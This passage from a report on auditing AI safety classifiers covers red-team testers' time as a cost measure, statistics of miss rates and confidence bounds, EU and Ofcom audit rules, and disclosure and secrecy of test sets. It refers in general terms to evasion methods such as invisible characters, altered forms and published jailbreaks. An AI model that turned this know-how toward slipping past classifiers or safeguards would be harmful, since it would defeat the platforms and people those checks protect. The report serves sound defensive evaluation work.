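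How far a company can rely on learning from real attacks therefore depends on severity, but testers still need a limit on their time. Clymer and colleagues set one by combining the two approaches. They want testers who are more capable than the expected attackers, adapt to the safeguards and earn large sums for getting past them. They then compare the time these testers need with the time real attackers would be willing to spend. If the testers need 200 hours and hardly any attackers would spend more than 50, the safeguard may be good enough even though it can be broken.

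The estimate of the attackers' patience is the weakest part of that comparison, because it comes from expert judgement and there are few or no past cases of the most severe harms to check it against. The groups being compared may also overlap. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they were extorting.

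## What an audit of an AI classifier has to show

An auditor who reports that a classifier "resists evasion" could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The classifier misses few of the evasions now in circulation | A recent random sample of real traffic, including items the classifier allowed, with reliable labels |
| The classifier's verdict does not depend on form | Paired tests of disallowed and harmless content in each form |
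| A capable adversary would find evasion costly | Skilled testers who know how the defence works, adapt to it, and record the time and money they spend |

A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose it catches only 10 of 100 disallowed posts written in plain words, and catches the same 10 in every changed form. Its verdicts do not depend on form, but it misses 90% of the posts.

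A low miss rate on current traffic may only mean that nobody has yet sent content in a form the classifier can't handle. Paired tests can find that weakness, but only in the forms the tester thought of, and an adversary can use others. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong against fixed lists of old attacks.

An evasion method can also be hard to find and still become common. If skilled testers need 200 hours to find one, the classifier looks strong on the day they finish. Once somebody publishes the method, others can copy it in a minute, and a sample of the following week's traffic could contain thousands of misses.

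### The average miss rate and the worst class

Suppose an auditor studies 100,000 evasive items. One technique appears in 47% of them, and the classifier misses 2% of those items. Another appears in 0.3%, and the classifier misses 90% of those.

| Technique | Items | Miss rate | Items missed | Added to the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 47,000 | 2% | 940 | 0.94 percentage points |
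| Rare | 300 | 90% | 270 | 0.27 percentage points |

Together the two techniques add about 1.2 percentage points to the overall prevalence-weighted miss rate, in which each technique's miss rate is multiplied by its share of the items. The worst-class miss rate is 90%.

The weighted figure matters to a platform that wants its users to see less banned content. Halving the miss rate for the common technique would catch 470 more items, while eliminating misses for the rare technique would catch only 270 more. The worst-class figure matters when people can choose their technique and need only one success, or when a single miss could do severe harm. A person who knows about the rare technique can expect the classifier to miss 90% of their items, even if few others use it.

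The weighted figure can also go out of date quickly. In Microsoft's loan-email case, the number of messages with one kind of invisible character rose about sixtyfold in a day. If the rare technique grew that much, it would appear in 18,000 items, and an unchanged classifier would miss 16,200 of them.

The worst-class figure depends on where the auditor draws the boundaries between classes. If the auditor puts both techniques into one class, the miss rate is 1,210 out of 47,300, or 2.6%, and the report no longer shows the 90% failure. An auditor should therefore choose the classes before seeing the results.

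Small classes produce the opposite error. Suppose there are 20 classes, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and the auditor tests 20 items from each. There is a 79% chance that at least one class will appear to have a miss rate of 15% or more. Before calling a class the worst, the auditor should test it again with new items.

A random sample is a poor way to find the rare technique. A sample of 386 evasive items, the size of the phishing study by Dalmiere and colleagues, would have about a 31% chance of containing no examples of it. A better method is to test a fixed number of items from every class, then weight the results by each class's real-world share. Items that combine techniques need their own class, or the auditor will count them twice.

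### What no misses in 300 trials means

Suppose an auditor submits 300 disguised items and the classifier catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A classifier with a miss rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. So at 95% confidence, a perfect score in 300 trials still allows a miss rate of about 1%. When there are no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

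The trials have to be independent. If the auditor rewords each of ten original posts in 30 ways, the 300 results may give little more information than ten independent trials would. If all versions of a post always get the same verdict, catching all 300 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

The limit also applies to the whole set, not to each class in it. An auditor who wants a 1% limit for each of ten classes needs 300 clean trials in each. To be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once, the auditor needs about 530 in each.

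Running more random trials does not show how well a classifier will stop an adversary who chooses which items to send. Suppose a classifier catches everything except one form that makes up one in 10,000 evasive items. A random test of 300 items has a 3% chance of including that form. The auditor's conclusion that the miss rate is below 1% would be correct, since the true rate is 0.01%, but someone who found the form and used it every time would always get through.

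### Expert time as a measure of cost

To support the claim that evasion takes a lot of effort, an auditor needs a way to measure that effort. One option is the number of hours skilled testers need to get past the defence. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, introduces the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which uses testers' time in this way.

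Averages of these hours can mislead. Suppose ten testers have 40 hours each, and three succeed, after 5, 12 and 30 hours. Those three times average about 16 hours, but that ignores the seven who failed. The report should give all the results, including the shortest time, because real attackers may share whatever the quickest of them finds.

If nobody succeeds in the 400 hours, the audit gives only an upper limit on the success rate. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the calculation for zero misses applies again, and the rate could still be as high as about one success every 130 hours. That assumption is doubtful because testers learn as they go. Ten people working 40 hours each provide only weak evidence of what one person could do in the 400th hour, so the auditor should report the longest individual effort as well as the total.

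The hours needed also depend on who the testers are and what they start with. A tester with a collection of published jailbreaks may need much less time than one starting with nothing. Automated tools can replace much of the work, so reporting hours without computing costs could make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is.

The usefulness of the answers testers obtain also matters. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends standard reporting of how easily people can bypass safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. An evasion that takes an hour but makes the answer useless may be less worrying than one that takes a week and leaves the answer intact.

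### What the European Union asks for

The Digital Services Act requires an independent audit of the largest online platforms and search engines at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. This assurance concerns whether the platform met its legal duties, so it does not provide a classifier's miss rate.

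The regulation's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, call for tests of algorithmic systems, such as adversarial testing, reproducing a platform's own accuracy figures, and running tests in a simulated environment. They also call for auditors to justify their sample sizes, for instance by identifying the margin of error. The recitals encourage testing a classifier on content whose form has been changed, but they do not require it, because recitals do not create duties of their own and adversarial testing could take other forms.

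Auditors also start from the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor has reservations about, the conclusion is "positive with comments". A platform whose benchmark contained only plainly worded posts could therefore get a positive conclusion with a comment about the missing tests. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform must later publish the audit report, so outsiders could at least read that comment.

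The Act separately requires transparency reports, which include the accuracy of automated moderation. According to the European Commission, companies have had to collect the data for these reports in a common format since July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the format, requires platforms to break down the moderation they do on their own initiative by type of content, detection method and restriction applied. Phishing has its own category, but the breakdowns do not separate phishing posts in plain text from those in images, and readers could not tell from the figures why a platform had removed twice as many disguised posts as before.

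### What UK bodies ask for

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has come closer to asking for changed-form tests, though its power to do so is narrow. It can order an online service to use accredited technology to detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. It has drafted the standards that this technology must meet, but a government minister still has to approve them.

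The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) requires a technology to respond effectively to a wide range of adversarial attacks, which by definition include evasion. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) gives examples of questions that assessors might ask. One is about how performance varies with characteristics of the input, such as text encoding or image resolution. Another calls for evidence from simulated attacks. Neither question specifies a paired test, but a developer could use one to answer both.

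The scoring would let a developer pass the relevant sections without adequate evidence from these tests. Each answer gets 5 points for robust evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations and 0 for inadequate evidence. The section on adversarial attacks has three example questions, worth 15 points in all, and a pass mark of 40%, or 6 points. A developer could pass it with 5 points for its measures against circumvention, 1 for its process for adapting to new threats and 0 for simulated attacks. The section on performance has five questions and a pass mark of 80%, so a developer could score 0 on the question about varied input and still pass with full marks on the other four. The final questions may differ, and a developer must also reach 60% for robustness as a whole.

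The draft awards points for the quality of the evidence and sets no maximum for either error rate. Developers must report the false alarm rate, but the miss rate is only listed among other relevant measures. Developers must still show that their technology can detect the content, but an audit of evasion would need the miss rate most.

Ofcom's concern about false alarms is understandable, because most of what these tools scan is harmless. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary on separate draft guidance about tools that look for harmful content before anyone reports it, argues that even a modest number of false positives could interfere disproportionately with free expression. The draft guidance describes using such tools as a trade-off between false positives and false negatives. A provider must estimate both to make that trade-off, but could do so without testing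 any altered content.

In 2025, Ofcom also proposed that providers check some of their existing tools against a set of criteria, according to the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (2025). Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published that November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect abuse images nobody has identified before. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on tools for a wider range of harms.

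The AI Security Institute's work is closer to the problem of jailbreaks, but it consists of proposals to developers. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan for evaluating the measures that stop users getting harmful help from a model. Following the plan could easily lead a developer to test changed forms, but the plan does not oblige anyone to.

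### What an audit report should disclose

Seven pieces of information would let a reader judge what an audit result means. The entries in the middle column are invented.

| Disclosure | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Classifier 4.1, with the March text decoder | An update can change the verdicts |
| Date | Traffic from January 2026, tests in March 2026 | Techniques can spread or disappear within weeks |
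| Threshold | 0.5, the same as in the live service | A lower threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms |
| Benign comparison | 2,000 harmless items in the same forms, 28 wrongly flagged | A classifier might catch a form by blocking everything written in it |
| Results by class | 600 items and the number missed in each of eight classes | The overall figure can hide one very weak class |
| Layers active | Prompt classifier only, with the model's refusals and the answer classifier excluded | A miss by one layer may not reach the user |
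| Sample source | Random draw from allowed and blocked prompts, labelled by two reviewers | The source determines which claim the result supports |

Results by class are particularly useful because readers can apply their own weights. A company with few image posts could give the image classes less weight, and a reader could recalculate the overall miss rate two months later if a technique had spread. This works only if the report gives counts as well as percentages, since a miss rate of 0% is much weaker evidence when it comes from 10 items than from 600.

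It can be hard to say which version of a classifier an audit covers, because a company may update it every few weeks and auditors can't start again after each small correction. Cyacomb, which makes detection software, asked Ofcom which changes would take a product outside its accreditation. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) leaves the effect of updates on re-accreditation for a later stage. One practical approach would be to rerun a fixed set of paired tests after every update and repeat the full audit if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

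The layers also vary between customers of the same company. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting on each major deployment separately, because a company may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. Britain's National Crime Agency made a similar point to Ofcom when it suggested assessing the whole process, since several tools may affect the result. Ofcom replied that it would not know during accreditation which service would use the technology, but would consider the setting before ordering a company to use it.

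### Secret test items and outside checks

Auditors have good reasons to keep the test items secret. A list of disguised requests that got past a classifier would help people who want to do the same. Publication can also ruin the test, because developers may train on the items, deliberately or by accident, and the classifier would then recognise them without getting better at catching new ones. Young suspected something like this when a guard model did far better on public prompts than on new ones.

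But secrecy also hides mistakes. Pinneri and Louizos published some of their paraphrases, so readers can see that one paraphrase changed the meaning of the original. If all the items are secret, outsiders can't check whether the altered versions were still disallowed, whether the labels were right or whether hundreds of items were near copies.

A dishonest test would be even harder to detect. Ofcom decided not to make developers use a common set of test data, partly because it could not easily tell whether they had used extra processing to improve their results. That is a strong argument for having someone else run the tests, but MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing.

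Independent testing is difficult in practice. Ofcom's 2024 consultation noted that Ofcom or an outside body would have to obtain and maintain suitable data. The National Crime Agency asked who could legally supply and store a collection that included real abuse images. Such a collection cannot be published, and even outside reviewers need legal authority to access it.

For most other content, an auditor can restrict access to the disallowed items and still let outsiders check the work. The auditor can publish the method, the counts for each class and the harmless items, and show the disallowed ones only to approved reviewers on a secure computer. The reviewers can check a random sample. If they relabel 100 items and disagree with three labels, the true error rate of the labels is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. That might be accurate enough for a classifier that missed 40% of the items,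 but not for one that missed 1%.

The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test set before the test begins. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. When reviewers receive the file, they can recalculate the hash and confirm that the auditor did not drop inconvenient items after seeing the results. A matching hash does not show that the items were well chosen or that the developer had never seen them.

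If the test runs on the developer's own service, the items are hard to keep from the developer because they all appear in its logs. The auditor can run a copy of the classifier on separate computers. Alternatively, the auditor can get the developer to agree not to train on the test traffic, and can replace some of the items for each test. A separate copy may differ from the live system. The European Commission's audit rules account for this by treating an error in the test environment that a platform provides as a misstatement, just like an error in its data. The auditor can check for differences by sending a few harmless items to both systems and comparing the scores.

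The same rules give auditors access to data, staff and computer systems that are closed to the public. They also discourage hiring an auditor that has sold the platform other services, including one-off tests of its moderation system. A company that paid a firm to improve its classifier should therefore hire a different firm to audit it.

Some examples can be published once the developer has fixed the weakness they revealed and the auditor has confirmed the fix. They are then less dangerous, and other researchers can use them to check the original result. Before publishing them, the auditor should consider whether they would still work on other companies' classifiers, which may not have the same fix.
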